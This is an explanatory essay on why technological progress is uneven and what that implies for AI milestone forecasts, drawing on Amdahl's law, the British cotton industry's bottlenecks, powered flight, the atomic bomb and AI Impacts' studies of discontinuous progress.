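# Why technological progress is uneven and surprising, and what that means for AI milestone forecasts

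## Milestones, bottlenecks and the stages from invention to wide use

A milestone narrative describes a technology's future as a sequence of a few achievements, each leading promptly to the next and to large effects. Such narratives are common in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that 2025 had brought software agents capable of real cognitive work, that 2026 would likely bring systems that could reach new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the physical world. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" by the 2030s. In his account, feedback connects the steps, as AI speeds up AI research and robots build more robots, and the whole path is "one smooth curve".

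Throughout the history of technology, progress has often stalled at an obstacle that few people had thought important, and a machine that works in a demonstration may take decades to reach wide use. Yet some technologies have advanced much faster than anyone extrapolating from the past would have guessed. The claim to test is that progress usually takes a less direct route than milestone narratives suggest, and that it can be surprisingly fast as well as surprisingly slow.

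The idea that innovation proceeds in ordered steps is older than AI. In the linear model of innovation, basic research comes first, then applied research and development, then production and diffusion. *The Linear Model of Innovation* traces the model's history. Many people who used or criticised the model over the past half-century took it for granted and cited no source for it. In *An Overview of Innovation*, Kline and Rosenberg objected that smooth, linear models misdescribe both the causes of innovation and their direction. For example, a fault that appears in production can send engineers back to the laboratory.

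### Surprises in both directions

Some of the broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, which studies past technologies to inform AI forecasts. Its report *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) found that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took a whole day to carry a message about as long as two tweets, and it failed completely after three weeks. Korzekwa argues that people trying to be the first to reach a milestone give up nearly everything except the property it requires. They also learn a lot from a crude version that they would not learn from a drawing of a better one.

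Progress after an invention can be very fast. The first laser, in 1960, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. After that, the intensity of the best artificial light source doubled every six months on average for more than fifteen years, whereas between 1800 and 1945 it had doubled about every ten years. Surgeons used a laser on an eye within 18 months of the invention. Someone who judged lasers by the first one would have badly underestimated their progress over the next decade.

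Korzekwa said he had not checked the patterns statistically, and he put the chance that at least one was mostly wrong at roughly 50%. He also named exceptions, including the first nuclear weapon, which was useful from the start, and computer hardware, which improved smoothly across several changes of underlying technology.

His colleague Katja Grace looked for discontinuities, meaning single advances worth many years of progress at the previous rate on a stated measure. Across 37 technological trends, Grace (2020) found ten events that were each worth more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and five more worth between ten and a hundred years. These findings show that large jumps happen, but ten in 37 should not be read as their normal frequency because, as Korzekwa noted, most of the technologies came to the group's attention as candidates for discontinuities.

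Heninger, also writing for AI Impacts, observed that periods of progress and stagnation commonly alternate within a technology. Several of his data series go flat during the Second World War, when research priorities changed. Stagnation can also have causes outside research, such as cheap fuel, which weakens the incentive to build a more efficient tractor.

Lists of steps can mislead pessimists as easily as optimists. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern criticised forecasters who treat every step in a chain as necessary, find one that looks hard and conclude that the technology will never arrive. A technology fails only if every possible route to it fails. This is a good reply to someone who says "never", but it is much less useful for predicting dates, since finding a route that works may take a long time.

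Milestones are also hard to forecast because the target can shift. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* suggests that progress on a poorly understood problem increases people's estimate of its size. As AI systems learned to recognise images, write essays and pass the bar exam, observers saw how much else "human-level AI" would have to include.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Part of the confusion in forecasts comes from people who use one name for several events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, dealt with this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mainly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They divided its arrival into three stages:

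- **Capability existence:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working, but broad social effects have not yet appeared.
- **Onset of societal transformation:** the technology begins to have measurable effects, at significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

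On this scheme, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The computer scientist is predicting a capability, meaning what a system can do under test conditions whether or not anyone uses it, while the economist is predicting what happens after deployment, when people use the capability in real settings. The deployment lag is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide use.

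Survey answers may not show how long that lag is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discussed, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. It seems safer to attribute the 69-year difference to how the questions were worded than to treat it as a measure of the deployment lag. Sarma and colleagues list it among the framing effects that make surveys hard to interpret, although elsewhere they come close to treating it as a deployment lag when they write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

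There are firmer numbers for other technologies. American manufacturers saw sector-wide productivity gains from electric power two to four decades after they first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues cited this case but warned against assuming that AI will repeat it. Companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system might also help with its own deployment.

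The warning is reasonable, but the ChatGPT figure supports only part of it. The figure shows how quickly people can get access to a tool, and a firm can give every employee access without reorganising any of its work. AI models drafted most of the review, with human researchers directing and checking them. The framework is useful for sorting predictions regardless of who drafted it, and the electrification figures are based on the historical studies that the review cites.

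Some important effects can come before the later stages. A system that can help someone attack computer networks may be dangerous even when only a few people have it, which is why Sarma and colleagues tied safety measures to capability and labour policy to observed economic change. However, legal or strategic constraints may keep a capable system inside the organisation that built it.

Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, found uncertainty in how people devise new technologies, how fast and how far those technologies spread, and how they eventually affect the economy. A correct forecast of an invention therefore still leaves its spread and economic effect uncertain.

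### What stands between an invention and its effects

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries, such as the growth in the number of homes with electric light. It involves more than selling copies of the first model. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) explains that earlier technological changes were delayed by decades or even centuries because early models suit only some uses, need improvements in power, efficiency and reliability, and force people to redesign whole systems around them.

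Much of that redesign consists of supplying complements, which are the things a technology needs in order to be useful, such as software for a computer, trained workers or suitable regulation. Complements matter most for a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that leads to further invention. Electricity is the usual example, because it can light a street or drive a loom. Each use needs its own equipment and skills, so one may spread years before another.

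A missing complement can become a bottleneck, the part of a system or process that currently limits the performance of the whole, as a one-lane bridge limits the traffic on a four-lane road. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, preferred the term "reverse salient" for a component that has fallen behind the rest of a technological system and holds it back. In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he said he took the phrase from a teacher's account of the Battle of Verdun, where a German advance pushed a dangerous bulge into the French line and the French concentrated their forces on correcting it.

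Hughes's main example was Thomas Edison's lighting system. Edison could not develop the whole system until he had a filament that lasted, so the filament was the place to concentrate effort. Hughes also mentioned the early Apple Macintosh, a good machine that customers could not find enough suitable software for. He thought "bottleneck" was too rigid and simple a word because a technology advances like a military front, unevenly and with retreats. An observer has to look along the whole line to see which part is behind.

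The lagging part can also be an institution. Hughes said that small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years because large power networks did not fit the patchwork of local governments that the British valued. Engineers also sometimes switch to a different system instead of repairing the part that lags. Edison's direct current was expensive to send over long distances, and he tried a new wiring scheme and storage batteries without fully solving the problem. Alternating current eventually solved it. Someone in the 1880s who listed the necessary improvements to direct current would have identified the obstacle but not the solution.

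### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A simple formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much a single obstacle can matter. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a new method makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster. That share now takes *p/s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up of the whole job, in the form that Saylor Academy, a provider of free online courses, teaches:

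speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p/s*)

Take a product that requires 100 hours of work, of which 60 are machining. A new tool makes the machining ten times faster, so *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 10. Machining falls to 6 hours, the other 40 hours stay as they were, and the product now takes 46 hours. The whole process is 2.17 times faster, which is a large gain but nowhere near ten. Better tools add little after that:

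| Speed-up of the machining | Hours per product | Speed-up of the whole | Other work as a share of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 times | 70 | 1.43 | 57% |
| 10 times | 46 | 2.17 | 87% |
| 100 times | 40.6 | 2.46 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 40 | 2.5 | 100% |

The last column shows why solving one problem makes another the limit. The other work takes as long as before, but its share of the total time has risen from 40% to 87%. A second tenfold improvement in machining would save 5.4 hours, while doubling the speed of the other work would save 20. If the other work also became ten times faster, the product would take 10 hours, 6 of them machining, so machining would again be the place to look for savings.

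Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the original argument without equations, in reply to engineers who wanted to build faster computers by connecting many processors (Amdahl, 1967). He pointed out that data-management "housekeeping" had accounted for about 40% of executed instructions for roughly ten years, the same share as the other work in the example above. This housekeeping seemed to have to be done in sequence. Designers of a dedicated machine might halve it but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third of its current level. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors shared the remaining work.

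Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. Two decades later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, described three scientific programs at Sandia National Laboratories in which the sequential part was 0.4% to 0.8% of the work. With 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200, but Gustafson and his colleagues reported 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. Scientists normally do this when they get a better computer, choosing a finer grid or more time steps and letting the program run for about as long as before. Almost all of the added work could be done in parallel.

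The same reasoning gives a much different result for the machining example. If the factory still spends 60 hours on machining and 40 on everything else, it gets machining that would once have taken 600 hours, and by the old measure its output is 6.4 times as large. But the value of the extra machining depends on the product. A finer grid improves a simulation without much extra work elsewhere, while extra machined parts are of little use if nobody has time to assemble them. Economists use similar ideas in models of "weak links", in which the worst-performing task limits the value of the rest.

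So the formula gives a ceiling for one particular way of doing a job. People can raise the ceiling by changing the job or by avoiding the slow part altogether, as they did with alternating current. OpenAI has applied this point to its own work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. The company also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the next important bottlenecks. Researchers disagree about how tightly those tasks will limit AI progress.

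It is easier to predict where the next bottleneck will be than how long it will take to remove. Amdahl remarked that it is difficult to foresee how engineers will overcome current bottlenecks, and that "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks", though he added that they had cleared each earlier one. The time also depends on how much attention a bottleneck gets. Rosenberg argued in *The Direction of Technological Change* that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, and that these come from the problems people happen to formulate and actively pursue. A slow step that takes 40 hours out of 100 may get little attention for years, then much more once the other steps are faster and it takes 40 hours out of 46.

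## Cotton textiles, 1733 to the 1830s: each solution exposed the next obstacle

The British cotton industry is the textbook case of inventors turning from one slow step to the next. Spinners twist loose fibre into yarn, and weavers interlace the yarn to make cloth. In the usual account, John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so yarn became scarce. Three spinning machines then made yarn abundant: James Hargreaves's jenny in the mid-1760s, Richard Arkwright's water frame later that decade and Samuel Crompton's mule in about 1779. Weaving was now the slow step, and Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in the 1780s. As the mills used more fibre, raw cotton became a constraint too.

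This outline is roughly right from the spinning machines onwards, although it doesn't show how long some steps took. Its first link, from the shuttle to the jenny, is doubtful.

### Cheap yarn

Before the machines, women and children spun cotton at home on wheels with a single spindle. The jenny let one person work many spindles, with a sliding clamp in place of the spinner's fingers, but its soft yarn could serve only as weft. Arkwright's water frame drew, twisted and wound in one continuous motion, and its tighter yarn could serve as warp. The mule could make both weft and warp yarn. British weavers had usually combined cotton weft with linen warp. According to the textile historian Styles, they began weaving Arkwright's yarn into all-cotton calico in about 1773.

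Estimates of the labour these machines saved vary widely. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) reviews the best-known ones, by Harold Catling. He estimated that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 50,000 hours by hand, under 2,400 hours on Crompton's first mule, and little more than 100 hours on a power-assisted mule by 1825. But these figures are for very fine yarn, with a count (the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound) of 80. Lancashire yarn in the mid-eighteenth century averaged about 16. Nobody in Britain spun 80-count cotton before the mule, so Catling's figure for hand spinning comes from India.

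For ordinary yarn, Maw and colleagues estimate that a hand spinner made about eight hanks a day and a worker on a 16-spindle jenny about 26. Sixteen times as many spindles gave a little over three times the output, partly because the machine broke more threads, which the worker had to stop and repair. Their broader estimates, which include the work of preparing the fibre but ignore differences in fineness, show how the gains continued. The last column gives them in working days, assuming 250 days a year.

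| Method or date | Yarn per worker per year (lb) | Worker-days per 100 lb |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hand wheel | 94 | 266 |
| Early jenny | 187 | 134 |
| Industry, late 1780s | 223 | 112 |
| Industry, 1817 | 894 | 28 |
| Industry, 1850 | 2,919 | 9 |

On these figures the early jenny halved the labour, and by 1850 later machines and improvements had removed more than 90% of what was left. Builders put more spindles on each mule and ran them faster, and by the 1830s one spinner, with children helping, could work two mules at once. The mule also replaced the jenny as the leading machine. By contemporary estimates, the jenny had 82% of machine spindles in 1784 and the mule 1%. By 1811 the mule had 90%, although that figure comes from a count by Crompton, who was seeking compensation from Parliament.

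### More weavers, and better paid

Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, and people bought more of it. There was no practical machine for weaving, so more cloth required more weavers. Unlike the fixed job in Amdahl's law, this one grew, and most of the new work was in the step that nobody had mechanised. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, assembled these figures for Britain:

| Year | Cloth woven by power | Power looms (thousands) | Handloom weavers (thousands) |
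|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1780 | – | – | 37 |
| 1792 | – | – | 95 |
| 1806 | 0% | under 1 | 184 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2.4 | 208 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14 | 240 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100 | 227 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225 | 60 |
| 1850 | 97% | 250 | 43 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400 | 10 |

The first two counts of weavers are rough, because Allen calculated them from the yarn available and an assumed output per weaver. Even so, the number of weavers clearly rose severalfold after spinning moved into mills.

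Weavers' pay also rose because their skill had become scarce. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average about a third more than a labourer, or 93% more than they would have earned at the 1768 ratio.

### The power loom's slow start

Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, suggested mechanising weaving over dinner with some men from Manchester in 1784, after others had mechanised spinning. He got the idea from mechanical figures that imitated human movement, and one example he gave was a chess-playing machine on show in London, which later turned out to be a fraud. His first loom needed two men to operate it. He patented improved versions and opened a mill with 20 looms, driven first by a bull and then by a steam engine. In 1790 his lessees built a mill for 400 looms, but it burnt down. By then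 Cartwright had spent about £30,000, and he never produced a loom that covered its costs.

William Horrocks of Stockport patented a power loom in 1802. It was slower than a good handloom weaver, averaging 35 shuttle crossings a minute over the working day against the weaver's 65. But a factory owner could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to tend it for less than handloom weavers earned. A dressing machine, patented in 1803 and 1804, also helped by stiffening the warp with flour before it went on the loom. Weavers had been stopping work to do this themselves. With the machine, one weaver and an assistant could run two looms.

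Allen argues that the handloom weavers' high pay made such a poor machine worth using. He modelled the cost of a standard piece of printing cloth, which sold for 300 pence in 1800–17. With a dressing machine, a power loom could match that price at 33 crossings a minute, just below the speed of Horrocks's loom. If weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, the cloth would have sold for 245 pence. To compete, the loom would have needed about 70 crossings a minute, which manufacturers did not reach until shortly before 1822. Inventors would have had to pay for many more years of development before earning anything from it.

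The close match between 33 and 35 is encouraging, but it depends on costs reconstructed using many later figures. A comparison with Ulster supports the general argument. Cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet Ulster's manufacturers, who paid lower wages, were still using handlooms in the 1840s. They began switching in the 1850s, after deaths and emigration during the Famine had pushed wages up. Allen notes, however, that the historian K. James found adoption remained slow even then because the looms needed further adjustment.

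The Economic Historian's *A Myth of Machines* argues that a lack of machines alone cannot explain why handloom weaving lasted, since steam-powered looms were already running. Cost also helps explain it, because a power loom could work and still save too little money to displace a weaver.

The power loom's advantage grew with use. Richard Roberts's improvements of 1822 raised the average speed to about 76 crossings a minute, and by 1836 looms were reaching about 100. Weavers also became better at running them. In a study of American weaving from 1802 to 1902, Bessen attributes much of the labour saving to the knowledge and skills weavers acquired rather than to new inventions. Historians still disagree about when the power loom became cheaper than hand weaving. The economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that hand weaving could still compete for one fabric in the mid-1830s. Allen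 and John Lyons, whose cost data Allen used, put the change earlier. Part of the disagreement is over whether a weaver tended one loom or two.

Handloom weavers' pay fell before their jobs disappeared. Their earnings began to drop after 1815 and collapsed in the 1820s, while their numbers were still close to the peak. Between 1832 and 1845 their numbers fell from 227,000 to 60,000. By the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver. Allen blames the power loom, which drove down the price of cloth. That explanation fits the later years better than the early ones, because power looms wove only about a tenth of the cloth in 1820. The trade had also gained 32,000 weavers since 1812, and competition among them probably held down their pay.

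### Raw cotton and Rosenberg's "focusing devices"

Britain grew no cotton, and the new mills needed far more than its existing suppliers had been sending. In the mid-1760s Lancashire bought about four-fifths of its cotton from the Americas and the rest from the Old World, mainly the eastern Mediterranean. Much of the later growth in supply came from the American South, where planters expanded the crop with enslaved labour after Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 made it quick to remove the seeds from short-fibred cotton. By 1850 Britain was importing about 600 million pounds of cotton a year. The danger of relying on one region became clear in the 1860s, when the American Civil War cut off the supply and caused a "cotton famine" in the mills.

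Rosenberg used several of these episodes in 1969 to explain why inventors work on one problem and not another. Firms always want to reduce costs, so that desire cannot explain which cost they try to reduce first, but an imbalance between connected steps can. When one step is much slower than its neighbours, engineers have a specific problem to solve and a good idea of what solving it would be worth. Rosenberg called such pressures "focusing devices" and a chain of them, as in cotton, a "compulsive sequence".

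His best-documented examples come from engineering. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited tools made of a new steel that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with a previous limit of about 22 for heavy cuts. Existing machine tools were too weak and slow to take full advantage of the steel, so manufacturers redesigned the machines' frames, gears and controls. Some of the new gear mechanisms went well beyond what the steel required. The size of an imbalance is therefore a poor guide to the size of the invention it can lead to.

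Rosenberg also counted strikes and interrupted supplies as focusing devices. During the cotton famine, manufacturers found ways to waste less cotton, but also made improvements that saved labour and capital. Roberts had improved the power loom in 1822. In 1825, after the highly skilled mule spinners went on strike, a delegation of Manchester manufacturers asked him for help, and he invented a self-acting mule. Weaving was still the slower step, but the strike gave his customers a more urgent reason to change spinning.

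That flexibility makes the theory easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Some earlier pressure could explain almost any invention, and Rosenberg himself wrote that historical examples prove nothing on their own. He also thought pressure was not enough unless people were able to respond to it. He suggested that imbalances had produced fewer inventions in farming because farmers, unlike factory engineers, usually lacked the training to solve the technical problems they noticed.

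### Where the tidy sequence fails

The main reason to doubt that the flying shuttle led to the invention of spinning machines is its timing. Kay patented the shuttle in 1733, but Lumen Learning's *Technological Developments in Textiles* dates its wide use around Lancashire to after 1760, when his son Robert designed an attachment called the drop box. Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in 1764, so faster weaving had only a few years to create a shortage of yarn. The shuttle's benefits for cotton were also limited, because it helped most with wide cloth and most Lancashire cottons were narrow. Lewis Paul had also patented a spinning machine in 1738, when few cotton weavers can have been using the shuttle.

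Spinning may still have been a bottleneck for other reasons. Allen argues that the wool industry's long expansion had used up the supply of women spinners and raised their pay before Hargreaves and Arkwright started work. Other historians dispute his evidence on spinners' earnings. Either way, Kay's shuttle is not needed to explain the jenny.

The link from cheap yarn to the power loom is stronger, though it explains Horrocks's loom better than Cartwright's. Cartwright began work on his loom in 1784, and in the late 1780s weavers earned about as much as labourers. Their pay rose sharply only a decade later, when Horrocks was developing his loom. The power loom also affected spinning in turn. James Montgomery, a Scottish mill manager, reported in 1832 that its spread had encouraged coarser cloth, and that spinners had gone back to machines descended from the water frame to supply the yarn.

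### The view from 1780

A careful observer in 1780 could have predicted more work for weavers. Jennies and water frames were in commercial use, Crompton had just made his mule public, and yarn was likely to become cheaper. There was no machine to weave the extra yarn, so weavers would have more to do if customers wanted much more cotton cloth. It was reasonable to expect that they would, although all-cotton British calico was only about seven years old. The observer might also have guessed that somebody would try to mechanise weaving next.

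It was much harder to guess when a machine would succeed. Cartwright's first patent would have been a misleading sign that weavers had only a few years left, and the fire of 1790 a misleading sign that they were safe. The first commercial power loom came in 1802, and it took another 30 years for power looms to weave more than half of Britain's cotton cloth. A man who took up weaving at 20 in 1780 would have been 60 when the number of handloom weavers peaked. Someone who made the same choice in 1812, after three decades of growth, would have seen his earnings collapse before he was 40.

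A general forecast about machines and textile workers would not have helped much either, because mechanical spinning took work from women who spun at home and created it for handloom weavers, most of them men. In 1832 there were still 227,000 handloom weavers, so an observer who looked only at their number would have found little wrong, even though their pay had already collapsed.

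## Powered flight and the atomic bomb: a feeble first version and a decisive one

Like Cartwright's loom, the first aeroplane worked but had no practical use. On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds and the last 852 feet in 59 seconds. A gust then overturned the machine, and it never flew again. The atomic bomb had no such stage. The United States tested one in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another three weeks later. People who argue about how suddenly AI will change the world often cite one case or the other.

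### Langley's engine and the Wrights' gliders

Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had far more money than the Wrights and a head start. In 1896 one of his unpiloted steam-powered models flew more than half a mile over the Potomac. The War Department later gave him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a man. Langley concentrated on the engine, and his assistant Charles Manly eventually got about 52 horsepower from a remarkably light one. The rest of the aircraft was largely an enlarged copy of the model, a design that was steady in calm air but gave a pilot little means of correcting a roll. Manly, who had no flying experience, was also the pilot. A catapult on a houseboat launched him on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and both times the aircraft fell straight into the river.

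Otto Lilienthal, a German who had made many successful glider flights, lost control of a glider in 1896 and died, and the Wright brothers decided to solve the problem of control before they fitted an engine. They built a kite and then three gliders. When the second glider produced much less lift than they expected from published figures, they made a small wind tunnel and measured wing shapes themselves. In the autumn of 1902 they made hundreds of glides, the longest just over 600 feet, and learned to turn and to recover from gusts. After that, an engine of about 12 horsepower was enough for powered flight.

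Poor control probably didn't cause either of Langley's crashes. He blamed the launching gear, and many engineers since have blamed a frame that was too weak. In either case, Manly had no chance to fly the machine. The Wrights' bigger advantage was that they could recover quickly from failures. A bad glide usually meant repairs and another attempt, while Langley's first crash delayed him by two months and his second ended the project.

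The Wrights needed almost two more years to make a practical aeroplane. In October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in about 39 minutes, circling a field near Dayton, Ohio. The US Army did not buy one until August 1909, for $30,000. The brothers caused part of that delay. They refused to demonstrate the aeroplane without a contract because they were afraid that competitors would copy the design, and they did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908. Officials were reluctant to buy it without seeing it fly.

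Several well-known people had said that none of this would happen, although popular versions of their remarks are often blunter than the originals. The physicist Lord Kelvin is supposed to have declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. That line appears to have no contemporary source, but he did write in an 1896 letter that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901 that carrying even one man through the air at will would require a new metal or a new force. A *New York Times* editorial, published two days after Langley's first crash and ten weeks before the Wrights flew, suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

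Newcomb's mistake is the most useful of these because he gave a reason. Like Langley, he thought the obstacle was building an engine that was light and powerful enough. Engine builders were already solving that problem, and the Wrights had found a different one. The Wrights were sometimes pessimistic too. In 1908, Wilbur recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years.

### From "moonshine" to Hiroshima

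In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". According to *The Times*, he was discussing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. He was right about that method. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction in which each splitting atom would set off others. He did not know which element would sustain it. Chemists in Berlin found the answer in December 1938, when they split uranium, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years later.

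The main difficulty in those seven years was industrial. A chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of suitable material, and in 1939 nobody had more than traces of it. The physicist Edward Teller later recalled that Niels Bohr, who had worked out much of the theory of fission, had said a bomb was impossible unless the United States turned itself into one huge factory. Bohr was right that production was the main obstacle, but he had not expected a government to spend enough to overcome it.

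The Manhattan Project, which the US Army took over in 1942, cost about $2 billion, or around $23 billion in 2018 dollars according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). More than 80% of the money went to the two sites that produced fissile material, Oak Ridge in Tennessee (enriched uranium) and Hanford in Washington State (plutonium). The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the weapons, took about 4%. The project made two decisions that a private firm would have struggled to justify. It built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant at once, because nobody knew in advance which would work on a large scale. It also borrowed some 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use as an electrical conductor in place of copper, which was scarce in wartime.

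These conditions help explain why the first bomb was already useful. Korzekwa argues that the project's staff had to produce a weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. With more time and material, they would probably have built a test device first, and it would most likely have been useless as a weapon. It could have been too heavy for an aircraft to carry, for example, even if its explosion was powerful.

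Some people find this explanation too elaborate. They say even a crude bomb was bound to outclass every earlier explosive, because splitting atoms releases vastly more energy than burning chemicals. That must be a large part of the reason. But the laser also had an enormous physical advantage over earlier light sources, and the first one was still of little use. Its builders could make another cheaply, so they had no reason to wait for a good one. Grace adds that scientists did not realize the bomb was possible until it was already worth a huge effort to build. There was no long period, as there was in aviation, when enthusiasts could make feeble versions at their own expense.

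### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa lists patterns in major advances, using flight and the bomb among the examples. The first pattern is that early versions are nearly always poor. The first aircraft to fly nonstop across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a modified bomber that sacrificed nearly everything else for range, and it crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient.

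Flight and the bomb both fit his second pattern, that improvement speeds up after the breakthrough. The fastest speed across the Atlantic took about 300 years to double under sail and about 50 under steam. Aircraft then doubled it twice in less than 40 years. The energy in a given mass of conventional explosive rose by 20% in the century before 1945. By 1960, some nuclear devices had a thousand times the energy density of the first bomb.

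The third pattern is that major advances usually follow rapid but less famous progress. Penicillin, for example, arrived when public health and the treatment of bacterial infections were already improving greatly, partly through a drug so much better than its predecessors that people called it the "magic bullet". Korzekwa is less sure of this pattern because progress on many measures was accelerating between about 1700 and 1950, and every point on an accelerating curve follows an unusually good period.

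Korzekwa's fourth pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. Manhattan Project scientists gave widely varying estimates of the bomb's power, and some expected it to fail completely. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin largely caused a ten-year delay in its development. Korzekwa distinguishes this uncertainty from ignorance, since the researchers mostly agreed on what the open questions were. If he is right, expert disagreement about whether a method will work is only weak evidence that it is far from working.

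### Counting the jumps

Korzekwa took many of his examples from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which was also the source of Grace's count of discontinuities. The researchers collected suggested cases of sudden progress, chose measures for which they could find historical data, and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record came. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it arrives 95 years early. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be meaningful.

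AI Impacts examined 38 trends by its final count (Grace's introduction gives 37) in about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, 39 of them worth a century or more. Many of the trends before these jumps were too irregular to support a firm conclusion, so only Grace's ten events qualified as both robust and worth more than a century. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump that large and clear, a share AI Impacts treats as a loose upper limit because of how it chose the trends. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

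Grace also noticed that a jump often marks the start of a faster period. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect more fast progress.

The results for aircraft and bombs depend heavily on what the researchers measured:

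| Measure | Event | Size of jump |
|---|---|---:|
| Record airspeed, 1903–1976 | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 19 years |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 years |
| Energy per weight of explosive | First nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 years |
| Cost-effectiveness of explosives | First nuclear weapons, 1945 | no clear gain |

Airspeed records had no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress until 1956, but the same gradually improving aircraft produced a 351-year jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. Grace attributes this to range, since an aeroplane could not compete for the transatlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which the best ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead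 of the ships. By the time aircraft had the range, they were about four times as fast as a liner, so the first record-setting flight reflected sixteen years of steady improvement all at once.

Someone who had followed speed and range separately could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone watching rocket speeds climb could have expected a leap in the speed of long-range weapons.

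The atomic bomb was a huge jump in explosive strength, but how many years of earlier progress it was worth depends heavily on the trend line. By Grace's figures, explosives went from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. If strength had been growing by a constant percentage, the jump was worth between five and six thousand years of progress, close to AI Impacts' estimate. If it had been growing by a constant amount, the jump was worth about three million years.

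Cost is the more serious complication. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that early nuclear weapons were a cheaper way of causing explosions than conventional ones, although it considers its data weak. Across the whole project, measures of a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A designer can double a ship's length by sacrificing other things, as the builders of the 1919 aircraft did to increase range, but doubling the ship's value to its owner is much harder.

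### What the Wright Flyer and the bomb say about prototypes

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who both consider advanced AI dangerous, disagree about how abruptly it will arrive. In a 2021 discussion published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, they argued about powered flight and the atomic bomb. Christiano expected AI to develop like aeroplanes, computers, cars and nearly everything else. He said Yudkowsky was in effect predicting that AI would develop like nuclear weapons, which Christiano placed at the outer limit of what was plausible. He said the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as it improved. He thought this was closely connected to why so few people had been working on flight.

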